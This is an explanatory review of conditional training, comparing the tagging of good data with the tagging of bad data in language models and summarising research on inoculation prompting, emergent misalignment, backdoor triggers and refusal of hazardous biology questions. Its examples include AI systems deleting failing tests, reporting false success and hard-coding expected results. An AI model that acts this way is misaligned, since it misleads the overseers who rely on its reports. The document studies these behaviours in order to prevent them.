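# Marking good data versus marking bad data when conditioning language models

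## How a tag conditions a language model

In conditional training, developers put a short label, or tag, before a piece of training text to mark what kind of text follows. The model learns to continue text differently depending on the tag, so whoever runs the model later can choose the kind of output by choosing the tag. Researchers have used the method to control topic and style and to reduce offensive language. Developers can also apply it to text that shows AI systems behaving well or badly.

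There are two obvious ways to condition a language model with a tag. One is to tag good behaviour in the training data and include the tag when the model is deployed. The other is to tag misbehaviour and leave the tag out. In principle these are opposite versions of the same method, but they may differ in how the model behaves without a tag, how dangerous it is that the tag can switch the model's behaviour, and how much harm mislabelled text does.

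### Next-token prediction, with a tag and without

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole text x, made of tokens x₁ to xₙ, is the product of these steps:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss. At each position, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so it is high when the model confidently predicts the wrong token and near zero when it confidently predicts the right one. Over a large body of text, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If some of the training texts with a certain opening continue with a lie, a well-trained model given that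 opening will lie about as often as those texts do, because the loss doesn't depend on whether a continuation is honest.

A tag changes the context from which a language model makes its predictions. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) trained a model of 1.63 billion parameters on sequences that each began with a "control code" naming the text's source or genre. (Later papers use the term "control token"; both are tags.) The model learned p(x | c), the distribution of texts x given the code c, so every factor in the product above also depends on c. When prompted with "A knife", the model wrote a scene with a scream and a spider under the code for horror fiction, and a satisfied customer's review with a rating of four out of five under the code for product reviews.

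The model learns to use the tag without being instructed to, because the tag helps it predict the text that follows. Suppose an AI system in a story cannot get its code to pass a test, and the tag appears only before stories in which the system admits this. Training then raises the probability of the admission when the tag is present, and otherwise moves the probabilities towards whatever the untagged stories contain, which may include the system quietly deleting the test. If the tag were placed at random, it would carry no information about the continuation, and the model would not learn to use it.

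The absence of a tag is also a condition. If developers tag all their good text, the model learns what text looks like with the good examples taken out, so it does not treat untagged input as an average of everything it has read. The model uses the same weights for tagged and untagged text, so the two distributions share grammar and knowledge of the world. This lets the model learn from text that its developers never want it to imitate, but it also means that the separation between the distributions may be imperfect.

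### Keeping the tag out of the loss

Developers usually want the model to use the tag as context without learning to generate it. They do this with loss masking, which sets the loss to zero at chosen positions. The masked tokens stay in the model's input and influence every later prediction, but the model isn't trained to predict them. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web address before its text and computed the loss only on the document, because training on the address tokens slightly hurt performance on downstream tasks in preliminary runs.

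Another reason to exclude tags from the loss is that a model that has learned to predict them can produce one in the middle of an answer, and the rest of the answer will then depend on it. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, included their tags in the loss, and in most of their experiments they had to block the tags during generation by setting their probability to zero.

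Some methods need the tag in the loss so that the model learns to predict it, because they use that prediction to detect harmful text. Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025), in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, fine-tuned a model to emit a special token whenever its output was harmful or about to become so. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, inserted a warning token at 5% of positions throughout unsafe passages. When their model generates text, a search procedure looks one token ahead, discards the half of the candidate continuations with the highest probability of the warning token, and picks the most likely of the rest. The schemes compared below differ in that the developer supplies the tag.

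### From a score to a label

A pretraining corpus is too large to tag by hand, so a classifier, usually a much smaller model, scores each text, and a threshold turns the score into a label. Korbak and colleagues scored each sentence (or each line of code) and put a "good" tag before it if the score reached the threshold and a "bad" tag otherwise.

The threshold forces a yes or no on a matter of degree, and a lot of text can fall in the doubtful middle. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) ran a toxicity classifier over Reddit posts that had failed an earlier toxicity filter, and used two thresholds to sort the sentences. Sentences scoring below 0.0001 counted as not toxic (97 million tokens), those above 0.99 as definitely toxic (34 million), and those in between as possibly toxic (81 million). With a single threshold,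 every sentence in the middle group, which held more than a third of the tokens, would have been labeled either toxic or not toxic.

Whether it is better to label too much text as bad or too little depends on what the developer does with the label. Wang and colleagues could safely mask the loss on both possibly and definitely toxic sentences. They had to restrict a harsher method, which penalises the model for giving a labelled token high probability, to the definitely toxic sentences, because using it on the possibly toxic ones slightly degraded the model. Maini and colleagues deliberately erred toward labelling too much. They scored each text from 0 to 5 with two classifiers and kept the higher score, to miss as little unsafe text as possible. This rule also puts more harmless text under the warning label.

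### Where in training the tags go

Tags can enter training at three stages. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model with random weights learns from a very large general corpus. Midtraining is a shorter stage near the end of pretraining that keeps the next-token objective but uses more carefully selected documents. Fine-tuning comes last and uses much smaller sets of examples, often conversations, to turn the model into an assistant. Wang and colleagues' experiment is close to midtraining, because they took a one-billion-parameter model almost at the end of its pretraining and mixed the Reddit text into the last four billion tokens.

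Adding a tag late in training makes the model worse at first if the tag is a new token, because the model hasn't yet learned a representation of it. In their fine-tuning runs, Korbak and colleagues initialised each new tag's embedding as the average of all existing token embeddings plus a little noise, but both behaviour and capability still dipped for the first 100 million tokens. A fixed phrase in ordinary words avoids this problem.

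Tags introduced late may also wear off more easily. Maini and colleagues compared introducing the warning token in pretraining with introducing it only in fine-tuning. After they fine-tuned both models on harmless school mathematics, harmful requests succeeded about 8% of the time with the first model and about 30% with the second. I don't think timing explains the whole gap. The 8% matches their figure for the complete recipe, which also included rewritten harmful text, refusals and moral instruction, and those additions alone had lowered the rate from 38.8% to 20.0%.

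### Why keep the bad text at all

Deleting text that shows misbehaviour is the simplest way to handle it, but this can make a model both less capable and less safe. On two of the three tasks that Korbak and colleagues studied, filtering reduced general ability more than any other method they tried. When Maini and colleagues trained only on the texts with the safest score, attacks succeeded 43.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% with unfiltered data. They attribute this to the model never having been trained on unsafe text, and so not having learned how to respond to it.

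The most direct evidence comes from Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They pretrained a series of one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text, adding posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, in proportions from 0% to 25%. The additions made the raw model more toxic. On Toxigen, a test built around remarks about minorities, the toxicity score (out of 100) rose from 41.4 with clean data to 49.5 with 10% 4chan data. But the toxicity was easier to remove. A prompt asking for respectful output lowered the clean model's score to 32.1 and the 10% model's to 29.1. Weak steering, which shifts the model's internal activations away from a direction associated with toxicity, lowered the scores to 36.3 and 16.3 respectively.

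Li and colleagues attribute this to how the model represents concepts internally. A concept that is rare in the training data shares its direction in the model's activations with unrelated concepts, so pushing against it affects them too. With more examples, the concept gets a more distinct direction. Consistent with this, simple classifiers applied to the activations detected toxic text better in the model trained on 25% 4chan data than in the one trained only on clean data.

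With more than 10% 4chan data, the steered models became more toxic again, though they stayed less toxic than the clean one. Stronger steering also damages general language modelling. At settings that do about equal damage (medium steering of the 10% model, strong steering of the clean one), the 10% model is far less toxic on Toxigen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.3 against 13.3). The models are also small, and toxicity is a much more superficial property than, say, deceit. Still, the result suggests that a model that represents misbehaviour distinctly should learn more easily to associate it with a tag.

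Wang and colleagues object to tagging itself. A model trained on tagged bad text still learns to produce that text, and someone who can manipulate the tag or has the weights may be able to make the model generate it. They propose keeping the bad text in the input but masking the loss on it, so that the model learns to understand the text without being trained to produce it.

Training on bad examples also risks emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad example. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Nature*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% before. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, stress that the misbehaviour is uneven from one question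 to the next. Betley and colleagues found no similar effect when the user in the training examples had explicitly asked for insecure code, so the context around a bad example affects what the model learns from it. Inoculation prompting relies on this effect of context by fine-tuning a model on flawed data under a prompt that requests the flaw, then removing the prompt when the model is used.

### The two schemes and a third

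In the *mark-good scheme*, the developer tags exemplary behaviour in the training data, leaves all other text untagged, and deploys the model with the tag present. In the *mark-bad scheme*, the developer instead tags only misbehaviour and deploys the model with the tag absent. The *deployment context* is the tag state, present or absent, in which the model serves users. The model's *untagged default* is how it behaves when its input has no tag, which in the mark-bad scheme is also how it behaves in deployment.

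In *two-sided marking*, a developer gives good and bad text different tags or different kinds of prompt. One of the methods Li and colleagues used for comparison starts each training text with a sentence labeling it a toxic or non-toxic post, then prompts the trained model with the non-toxic sentence. Korbak and colleagues also tag both kinds of text and generate text conditioned on the good tag, so their method is two-sided in training but resembles mark-good in deployment.

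| Scheme | Tag state in training | Tag state in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Mark-good | Exemplary text tagged, the rest untagged | Tag present |
| Mark-bad | Misbehaving text tagged, the rest untagged | Tag absent |
| Two-sided | Good text under one tag, bad text under another | Usually the good tag present |

A small example makes the difference concrete. A developer has 1,000 texts about the conduct of AI systems. In 200 of them the conduct is exemplary: a system owns up to a mistake that nobody would have noticed, for instance. Another 700 are ordinary, with a system doing routine work acceptably and no more. In the remaining 100 the system misbehaves, perhaps by deleting a failing test and reporting success. If the classifier gets every label right, the tags fall like this:

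| Texts | Mark-good | Mark-bad | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 exemplary | Tagged | Untagged | Good tag |
| 700 ordinary | Untagged | Untagged | Untagged |
| 100 misbehaving | Untagged | Tagged | Bad tag |

The ordinary texts carry no tag in any column, but their role depends on the scheme. Under mark-good, they are outside the deployment context, among 800 untagged texts that include all 100 misbehaving ones, and the deployed model takes its behavior only from the 200 exemplary texts. Under mark-bad, they are inside the deployment context and outnumber the exemplary texts by more than three to one.

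## Marking good data and deploying under the mark

In 2023, Korbak and colleagues trained small language models on text in which almost every sentence carried a good or a bad tag, then had the models generate text after the good tag. Later proposals for tagging good text build on this experiment, but it is only indirect evidence about tagging good text alone, because they tagged the bad text as well.

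### The 2023 experiment

Korbak and colleagues scored each segment (a sentence of prose or a line of code) with a reward function that gave better text higher scores. They tagged a segment as good if its score reached a threshold and bad otherwise, but left about 1% of sentences untagged. They then trained with the ordinary next-token objective. To generate prose, they started with a good tag and blocked both tags after it. For code, they blocked only the bad tag, let the model write a good tag before each line, and deleted those tags afterwards.

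CTRL used one code for a whole document, but Korbak and colleagues found that tagging each segment worked substantially better. For example, a forum post with five civil sentences and one insult can get five good tags and one bad one, instead of a single label for the whole post.

Each model had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.32 billion tokens, the recommended amount for that size under the scaling laws of the time. Each of the three tasks had an automatic scorer. For toxicity, the reward was minus the probability that the text was toxic, as estimated by a classifier called Detoxify. For personal information, it was minus the number of items such as names, email addresses and phone numbers that a detector found per character. For code style, it was minus the number of violations per character of PEP 8, the Python style guide.

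The researchers compared conditional training with standard pretraining and with four other ways of using the same scores. Filtering drops documents with a low average score and repeats the rest until the token budget runs out. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of the tokens in bad segments. Reward-weighted regression gives segments with a higher reward more weight in the loss. Advantage-weighted regression instead bases the weight on the reward minus the model's own estimate of it.

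They then scored 4,096 samples from each model. Average toxicity was 0.0141 with standard pretraining and 0.0011 with conditional training, roughly a thirteenfold drop, and it was still falling when training ended. Conditional training also gave the best score of any method on personal information, and only filtering beat it on code style. But the same scorers had assigned the tags, so these results show only how well the models learned what the scorers measure. A model could get a good toxicity score by producing toxic text that Detoxify fails to detect.

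Conditional training lost little ability on prose. It did slightly better than standard pretraining on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. After fine-tuning on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, it came closer to standard pretraining than any other method did. Its samples were somewhat less varied. The loss was clearer on code, where it fell behind standard pretraining on HumanEval, a test of whether generated programs work. Filtering and both regression methods matched or beat conditional training on that test.

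Introducing the tags earlier helped. Korbak and colleagues also tried adding them after half or nine-tenths of ordinary pretraining. On personal information, the model with tags from the start scored 0.0013 (lower is better), compared with 0.0018 when the tags were added halfway through and 0.0023 when they were added for the last tenth.

To test robustness, the researchers had another language model write prompts likely to draw out bad text, used the most successful prompts as examples for the next round, and repeated this for ten rounds. On toxicity and personal information, the conditionally trained models scored up to ten times better than the standard ones, but their scores worsened over the rounds with no sign of levelling off. Unlikelihood training was more robust on toxicity. The attacker's prompt always came after the good tag, and the bad tag was blocked, so the test doesn't cover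 an attacker who can change the tag.

### Why conditioning on a good tag works

Bayes' rule describes what a model would generate if it learned the tag perfectly:

p(x | good) = p(x) · p(good | x) / p(good)

Here p(x) is the distribution of text in the corpus. With a threshold, p(good | x) is 1 for text that passes and 0 for text that fails. Under the good tag, the model therefore reproduces the passing text in its original proportions, so the tag does not favour excellent text over text that barely passes. Training only on filtered text has the same target distribution, but the conditionally trained model also learns from the failing text.

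A tag should also make the output harder to manipulate, for a reason that Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, set out. A model without a tag has to infer from the context c which kind of text f it is continuing:

p(next token | c) = Σ_f p(next token | c, f) · p(f | c)

Whoever writes the context can change the output by shifting p(f | c). If the developer supplies f as a tag, that factor drops out, but the context still affects the output through the other factor. This may be why the attacks on Korbak and colleagues' models kept improving.

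The method belongs to a family in which a model trains on data labeled by quality and the user then requests the best label. CTRL was a precursor, though its codes did not label quality. Quark (Lu et al., 2022) sorts a model's own samples into groups by reward, trains the model on them with a different token for each group, generates new samples with the top token, and repeats. Chain of Hindsight (2023) expresses the feedback in words. Its training sequences contain better and worse answers, with phrases that identify each, and the user later prompts with the phrase for the better one. In reinforcement learning, return-conditioned policies such as the decision transformer learn to predict actions from the reward that followed them, and the user then conditions the policy on a high reward.

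### What has followed

Much of the later work on alignment in pretraining changes the text instead of tagging it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) lists methods that remove selected knowledge or filter out individual tokens. Castillo and colleagues describe that paper's own method as adding first-person reflections to the data to give the model a particular persona.

Castillo and colleagues kept using labels, but they objected that a two-tag design makes developers choose the labels before pretraining and start again if they later want to control something else. They replaced the two tags with 844 features, each of which a developer can mark as present or absent, or leave out. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activations into components that people can often interpret. Their three-billion-parameter model receives the features through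 a separate channel that the text cannot alter.

The researchers steered the model toward a concept, then let an attacker add text to the instruction to remove the concept from the reply. When the attacker used an automatic prompt optimiser, the model kept 92% of its concept score, while two stronger open models steered by an ordinary prompt kept 26% and 19%. Pythia-2.8B, an older open model that Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned to follow lists of the same features in its prompt, is a closer comparison for a tag, and it kept 73%. The comparison doesn't show whether the new model gained more from learning the features early or from reading them through a separate channel.

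The model scored worse than a fine-tuned Pythia on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (35.0% against 38.6%). Castillo and colleagues attribute this to repeating their data nearly ten times. Even with this repetition, labelling used 5–10% of the compute budget, and labelling enough text to avoid it would have taken about half as much compute as pretraining. By Korbak and colleagues' account, their own labelling took little compute, since a small classifier is enough for two tags.

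The most detailed recent results for something like a good tag come from robotics. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A second model, the value function, estimates how many steps remain until the task succeeds. The researchers used it to calculate each action's advantage, which is how much better things go after the action than the value function predicted. Training examples include the phrase "Advantage: positive" if the advantage exceeds a threshold and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The researchers set the threshold for each task at the 30th percentile of the value function's predictions. They also omitted the phrase at random during training so that the model would learn to act without it. When the robot is in use, they give it the positive phrase.

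Training on the robots' own labelled attempts more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on folding varied laundry and making espresso. Some of that gain must come from the extra data. Folding T-shirts and shorts is a fairer test of the labels, because Amin and colleagues used the same data there to train with two other methods. These were advantage-weighted regression, which had also done poorly in the 2023 experiment, and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Both completed far fewer tasks per hour than the model trained with labels. Amin and colleagues argue that weighted regression largely wastes the worse data, while a model with labels trains on all of it.

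They also tried to remove one specific fault. They laid out a T-shirt in a position from which the earlier model often folded it wrongly, and counted a fold as a success only if the collar was centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no human corrections, the model succeeded 97% of the time.

A label can also fail because the model barely uses it. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ALIGN*, trained robots on 100 clean demonstrations and 100 containing mistakes and retries, then compared ways of producing the labels and of feeding them to the model:

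| Labels and how the model receives them | Bowl stacking | Key hanging |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 50.0% | 3.3% |
| Thresholded score in the style of π∗0.6, in the prompt | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| Best earlier thresholded score, in the prompt | 56.7% | 33.3% |
| Labels predicted directly by a classifier, in the prompt | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| The same labels, fed into the layers that generate movement | 90.0% | 56.7% |

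Each figure comes from only 30 attempts, so the smaller differences mean little. Still, the last two rows use identical labels, and success rose on both tasks when the label acted directly on the layers that generate movement. The problem may be milder in a language model, because the tag is already in the same stream as the output, but a developer should check that changing the tag changes the behaviour.

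### The case for tagging AI conduct

The most explicit argument for using conditional training on dangerous behaviour is a post on the forum LessWrong by Dearnaley (2023), *How to Control an LLM’s Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*. "P(DOOM)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. The argument has five premises:

1. A pretrained model has no goals of its own. It imitates the people who wrote its training text, including the deceitful ones, and the context determines which of them it imitates. Controlling the model therefore means controlling which characters it can produce.
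2. Labelling good and bad text throughout pretraining, then blocking the bad tag, achieves this better than later fine-tuning. This is Korbak and colleagues' result.
3. The result carries over to larger models and more abstract behaviours. Dearnaley assumes this "as seems likely".
4. Developers can build a classifier for a trait such as deceit. It only has to catch deceit by people who wrote in the past and weren't trying to evade it, which is much easier than catching a superintelligent AI.
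5. A capable model can extrapolate from good sentences to consistently good conduct. Hardly anyone is selfless all the time, but people often behave well for the length of a sentence, and the model only has to learn not to stop.

If all five hold, aligning AI up to about human level becomes largely a matter of building good classifiers. Dearnaley adds that if the model has learned to predict a deceit tag, developers can monitor the tag's probability just before they block it, as a possible warning of deceit.

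The first premise fits a freshly pretrained model better than one that has since gone through reinforcement learning, which rewards outcomes instead of imitation. Dearnaley notes other weaknesses. Someone has to list the categories of bad behaviour in advance, and a superintelligent system might invent new ones. Classifiers are hard to protect against deliberate attack. Binary tags treat matters of degree as all-or-nothing, and every change to the tags requires pretraining again.

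### From toxicity to honesty

The argument depends most on the third premise, because the 2023 experiment tested only properties that a simple program can detect in the text. An insult is usually visible in the sentence that contains it, but whether "All the tests pass" is honest depends on whether the speaker ran the tests and what they showed. Code style is slightly more like honesty in this respect, since whether a line breaks the rules can depend on the lines before it. It was also the only task where filtering scored better than conditional training, although code differs from prose in too many other ways for this to show much.

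The robotics results are more encouraging. The advantage labels worked even though whether a movement helps depends on what happens afterwards, which can't be seen in the movement itself. So a label can be useful even when it marks something that isn't visible in the data it's attached to. But Amin and colleagues had people record whether each attempt succeeded, and trained the value function on those records. The equivalent for honesty would be a record of what each speaker knew, which web text rarely provides. Developers who write their own stories about AI systems could provide it, since they decide what the system in the story knows.

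There is also evidence that pretraining text can shape broad dispositions. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding more positive discussion of AI to the pretraining data improved models' alignment scores, and that the effect was still measurable after fine-tuning. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) tested passages of reflection on safety. The model recognised 91.2% of unsafe responses when these passages were in both pretraining and post-training, compared with 80.4% when they were only in post-training, though a slightly larger share of the responses it flagged were safe. A model has to recognise a property before it can associate it with a tag, so this result makes the premise more plausible.

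Neither method involves tagging good conduct and then testing whether the tag controls it. A large model could probably learn an honesty tag if the labels were accurate. Getting accurate labels looks harder, and results for toxicity provide little evidence about that.

### Two meanings of a good tag

A "good" tag can mean that text scores above a threshold or that it is exemplary. Korbak and colleagues used the first meaning. For personal information and code style, they set the threshold at zero, so the tag meant only that the scorer had found no fault, and useless code could be tagged good if it was tidy. For toxicity, their threshold of 0.00056 must be a ceiling on the probability of toxicity, since the reward is never positive. That limit is strict, but dull or false sentences can easily meet it.

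Dearnaley adopted the stricter meaning in a later proposal, *A “Bitter Lesson” Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI* (2024). Training text would portray people realistically, including their selfishness and deceit. It would also portray AI systems that always act for the good of humanity, and an AI tag would enclose everything these systems say, think or do. In deployment, the developer would prevent the model from leaving that tag. This is much closer to a pure mark-good scheme than the 2023 post, whose main examples were tags for bad behaviour that the developer would block.

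In the earlier example, 200 of the 1,000 texts are exemplary, 700 are ordinary and 100 are bad. If the good tag means "acceptable", it goes on 900 texts, and only about 22% of what the model learns to produce under the tag is exemplary. If the tag means "exemplary", everything the model learns to produce under it is exemplary, but the model has only 200 texts from which to learn how to behave in deployment. Matching the 900 texts would take another 700 exemplary ones.

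Few such texts exist yet, because almost no human consistently meets Dearnaley's standard. A classifier therefore can't find enough examples on the web, and developers would have to generate a very large synthetic dataset. Dearnaley accepts that this would be a vast amount of work but expects AI to do most of it. A smaller dataset might be enough, since Korbak and colleagues mention that Google's PaLM 2, a 2023 language model, got good results on toxicity with tags on only a fraction of its pretraining data. But exemplary text has to show a model what to do, while toxicity tags mainly teach it what to avoid.

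The tagged text also needs many examples of an AI system doing routine tasks well. Suppose most of the 200 exemplary texts show an AI system confessing to a mistake. The model would learn that confessions are common under the tag, and might start confessing to mistakes it hadn't made. General knowledge can carry over from untagged text, but the developer can't count on that text to correct a skewed picture of how the system should behave.

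In return, the stricter meaning lets a developer leave doubtful text untagged. If the tag only means that text is acceptable, the developer has to decide whether to tag ordinary text near the threshold, and much of it will end up in the deployment context.

Developers can also tag data by its source. When a human expert took over from the robot to correct a mistake, Amin and colleagues labelled the correction positive regardless of what the value function predicted. This method takes little effort and needs no classifier, but it assumes the experts' corrections are always good, and Amin and colleagues acknowledge that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality.

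## Marking bad data and deploying without the mark

A developer who uses the mark-bad scheme trains the model on misbehaviour preceded by a tag that accounts for it. The model can then fit the bad text by learning what follows the tag, so training puts less pressure on it to misbehave everywhere. Most of the evidence comes from fine-tuning, where the tag is usually a sentence in plain English.

### Asking for the flaw in training

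Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) described inoculation prompting in October 2025, in separate papers that share the main title *Inoculation Prompting*. The forum post that announced both papers, also titled *Inoculation prompting*, gives the example of coding solutions that all cheat on their tests by hard-coding the expected results. Fine-tuning a model on these solutions would normally teach it to cheat. With inoculation prompting, the developer rewrites the training prompts to ask for the cheating, leaves the solutions unchanged, and drops the request when the model is in use. Wichers and colleagues propose this for cases where better oversight of the training data is too expensive or impossible.

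Tan and colleagues first tested the idea on harmless habits. They rewrote the answers to short maths questions in Spanish and in capital letters, keeping them correct. After fine-tuning on this data, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had both habits, even on unrelated questions. The researchers then repeated the training with "You always speak in Spanish" before every example. When they left that sentence out at test time, the model answered in English, but still often in capitals. When they trained with "You always capitalize your responses" instead, the model answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

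Another training mixture had half its answers in Spanish and half in French. This is closer to the mark-bad scheme, because only part of the data needs a tag. With no tags, the model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When only the Spanish half was tagged, with an instruction to answer in Spanish, the model reliably answered in French.

In a safety-related test, Tan and colleagues used three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. One contains insecure code, another contains answers that exploit their grading, and the third contains harmless but odd tastes in art and music, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. For all three, putting "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples substantially lowered the rate of misaligned answers when the models were tested without that sentence, though they still gave such answers in rare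 cases. Tan and colleagues claimed in the original paper's subtitle that the method can "suppress" traits, but in the conference version they claim only that it can "reduce" them.

The narrow behavior persisted without the prompt, and models trained on insecure code still wrote insecure code. Tan and colleagues suggest this happened because their prompt described general malice rather than the particular flaw. If they are right, a developer who wants to keep a specific flaw out of deployment needs a tag that describes it.

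The method also seems to work whether or not developers curated the pretraining data. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* tested it on three models with 6.9 billion parameters each, two pretrained on data curated to encourage good behaviour and one on unfiltered data. At all three strengths of prompt, its effect on the curated models was within three percentage points of its effect on the unfiltered one.

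### Why the request protects the default

Tan and colleagues explain the effect by how surprising the training data is. In next-token training, each example pushes up the model's score for the correct token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. If a model reads a maths question in English and gives a Spanish first word a probability of 0.01, the push towards Spanish is 0.99. Nothing in the context distinguishes these questions from others, so the model tends to learn Spanish as a general habit. If the context includes "You always speak in Spanish" and this raises the probability to 0.9, the push is only 0.1. The capital letters are as surprising as before, so the model still learns to use them.

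The researchers checked this by tracking a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, through training and measuring how likely it was, under a neutral prompt, to give replies that showed only one of the two habits. When the training prompt asked for Spanish, capitalised English replies quickly became almost certain, while the probability of Spanish replies without capitals soon stopped rising.

The content of the prompt matters too. On the insecure code, a prompt about malice worked, and so did one saying that the model's code often has a subtle error. A prompt with nearly the same wording as the second but no mention of errors failed, as did an arbitrary string of characters. Even small changes in wording mattered, and "malice" worked better than "evil". Wichers and colleagues found that prompts that draw out the behaviour more strongly also inoculate better, as the explanation predicts. The explanation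 also fits Betley and colleagues' finding that insecure code did no similar damage when the user in the training examples had asked for it.

A prompt can work even when the developer doesn't know which examples are bad. Tan and colleagues built a dataset of 6,000 insecure coding answers, each with a trigger string in the user's message, and 6,000 secure answers without it. Ordinary fine-tuning on this data produced a model that was misaligned whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers then trained with a prompt describing an assistant that is evil only when the message contains "an unusual token". This greatly reduced the trigger's effect, although the prompt didn't identify the string. Prompts that mentioned evil but no trigger reduced it much less. So a developer can sometimes do without a classifier for individual examples, but still needs to know what kind of flaw the data contains.

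The explanation is incomplete. On GPT-4.1, the prompt about Spanish also made the model slower to pick up capitals, which shouldn't have happened if the prompt only made Spanish less surprising. Qwen didn't show this effect. The prompt weakens the push toward the unwanted habit without removing it, so some of the habit can still carry over to the model's default behavior, where related prompts may bring it out.

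### A harmfulness tag in pretraining

The warning token that Maini and colleagues used in pretraining resembles an inoculation prompt, since it appears only in harmful text and users never supply it, but it differs in two ways. First, inoculation prompts come before the bad text, whereas Maini and colleagues scattered their token through it, so the first one appears, on average, about 20 tokens into a harmful passage. The model therefore also learns to begin harmful passages without a preceding warning token. Second, the model learns to predict the token, and their decoder uses those predictions to avoid harmful continuations.

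This makes it hard to say what the tag achieves by itself. The other measures had already lowered the success rate of harmful requests to 20.0%, and the complete recipe lowered it to 8.4%, so the tag accounts for at most 11.6 points of the reduction. Maini and colleagues don't say whether the special decoder was running when they measured the 8.4%, so some of those points may be due to the decoder. Instruction tuning for the models with the tag also included some tagged harmful replies, to keep the models from forgetting what the token meant.

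A follow-up by some of the same researchers suggests that the decoder matters. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and varied when the safety measures began. With the special decoder, models were safest when the measures, including the tag, began at the start of training. With ordinary decoding, the freshly pretrained models were safest when they trained on only safe text for the first 20% or 60% of training and the measures began after that. If the tag mainly worked by protecting the untagged default, an early start should have helped with ordinary decoding too.

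Sam and colleagues did find that simple classifiers applied to the model's final layer separated safe from harmful text more cleanly when the measures began early, especially when they included the tag. But a model can represent harmful text distinctly and still produce it without a tag, so Safety Pretraining is fairly weak evidence that the mark-bad scheme controls what an ordinary decoder generates.

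### Tagging hazardous knowledge

*Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) came closer to testing a bad tag on its own. Its method, Token Inoculation, is meant for knowledge with both good and bad uses, such as how viruses can be altered. The goal was a model that refuses dangerous questions without refusing ordinary ones in the same field.

The method has two stages. The first is continued pretraining, in which a finished model resumes next-token training on new documents. Lee and colleagues used 5,000 biology papers from a collection of hazardous material, along with 10,000 general documents, and put a new token before each sentence that scored as hazardous. The score compares a sentence's embedding (a list of numbers representing its meaning) with two groups of sentences, one containing laboratory terms such as "plasmid" and the other clinical terms such as "patient". The closer a sentence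 is to the laboratory group, the higher it scores. This measure is crude, and in one passage the token comes before a sentence of ordinary immunology about which immune cells control a viral infection. The token went before 40.5% of the sentences in the hazardous collection.

The second stage fine-tunes the model on 2,000 hazardous multiple-choice questions with the token just before the answer, which teaches it to give the answer, and on 500 of the same questions without the token, which teaches it to refuse. About 7,000 ordinary examples help it stay useful. Lee and colleagues mask the token from the loss in both stages, so the model never learns to write it. In deployment the token is absent, and the model should refuse hazardous questions.

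They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on dangerous biology, and general ability with three parts of MMLU covering biology, virology and subjects outside science. These are the results for Qwen2.5-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters:

| Training | WMDP-Bio (lower is safer) | MMLU average (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% |
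| Plain refusal training | 1.9% | 47.9% |
| RMU, a method for removing knowledge | 22.9% | 72.7% |

Random guessing on WMDP-Bio would score about 25%, so a model that scores 17.9% is often refusing to answer. Plain refusal training used the same refusals and ordinary examples but left out the hazardous answers. It made the model refuse almost all dangerous questions and many harmless ones. Its results also varied widely across three runs, while those of Token Inoculation were fairly stable.

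The gap was smaller when the models wrote their own answers instead of choosing from options. After plain refusal training, 3.5% of replies to the dangerous questions contained information that someone could act on, compared with 6.9% after Token Inoculation and 45.0% for the original model. The model trained with Token Inoculation refused fewer of the harmless virology questions, 30.1% compared with 48.2% after plain refusal training. A developer who cared only about blocking dangerous answers would still choose plain refusal training. Each method had only one run in this test.

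The benefit also depends on the model. Token Inoculation scored best on all five models that Lee and colleagues tried, by their own combined measure of safety and usefulness. But on Llama 3.1-8B the MMLU average fell from 71.9% to 56.2%, and 30.2% of the WMDP-Bio answers were still correct.

Practising the forbidden answers makes a model better at refusing. Lee and colleagues argue that a model that can predict the answer to a question learns to decide whether to refuse based on that answer, whereas a model trained only to refuse relies on how the question looks. To test this, they varied the share of correct answers in the tagged fine-tuning data from 30% to 100%. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge under the token were better at separating dangerous from harmless questions when the token was absent. The correlation was moderate (0.54, over 24 runs), so this is probably one cause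 among several.

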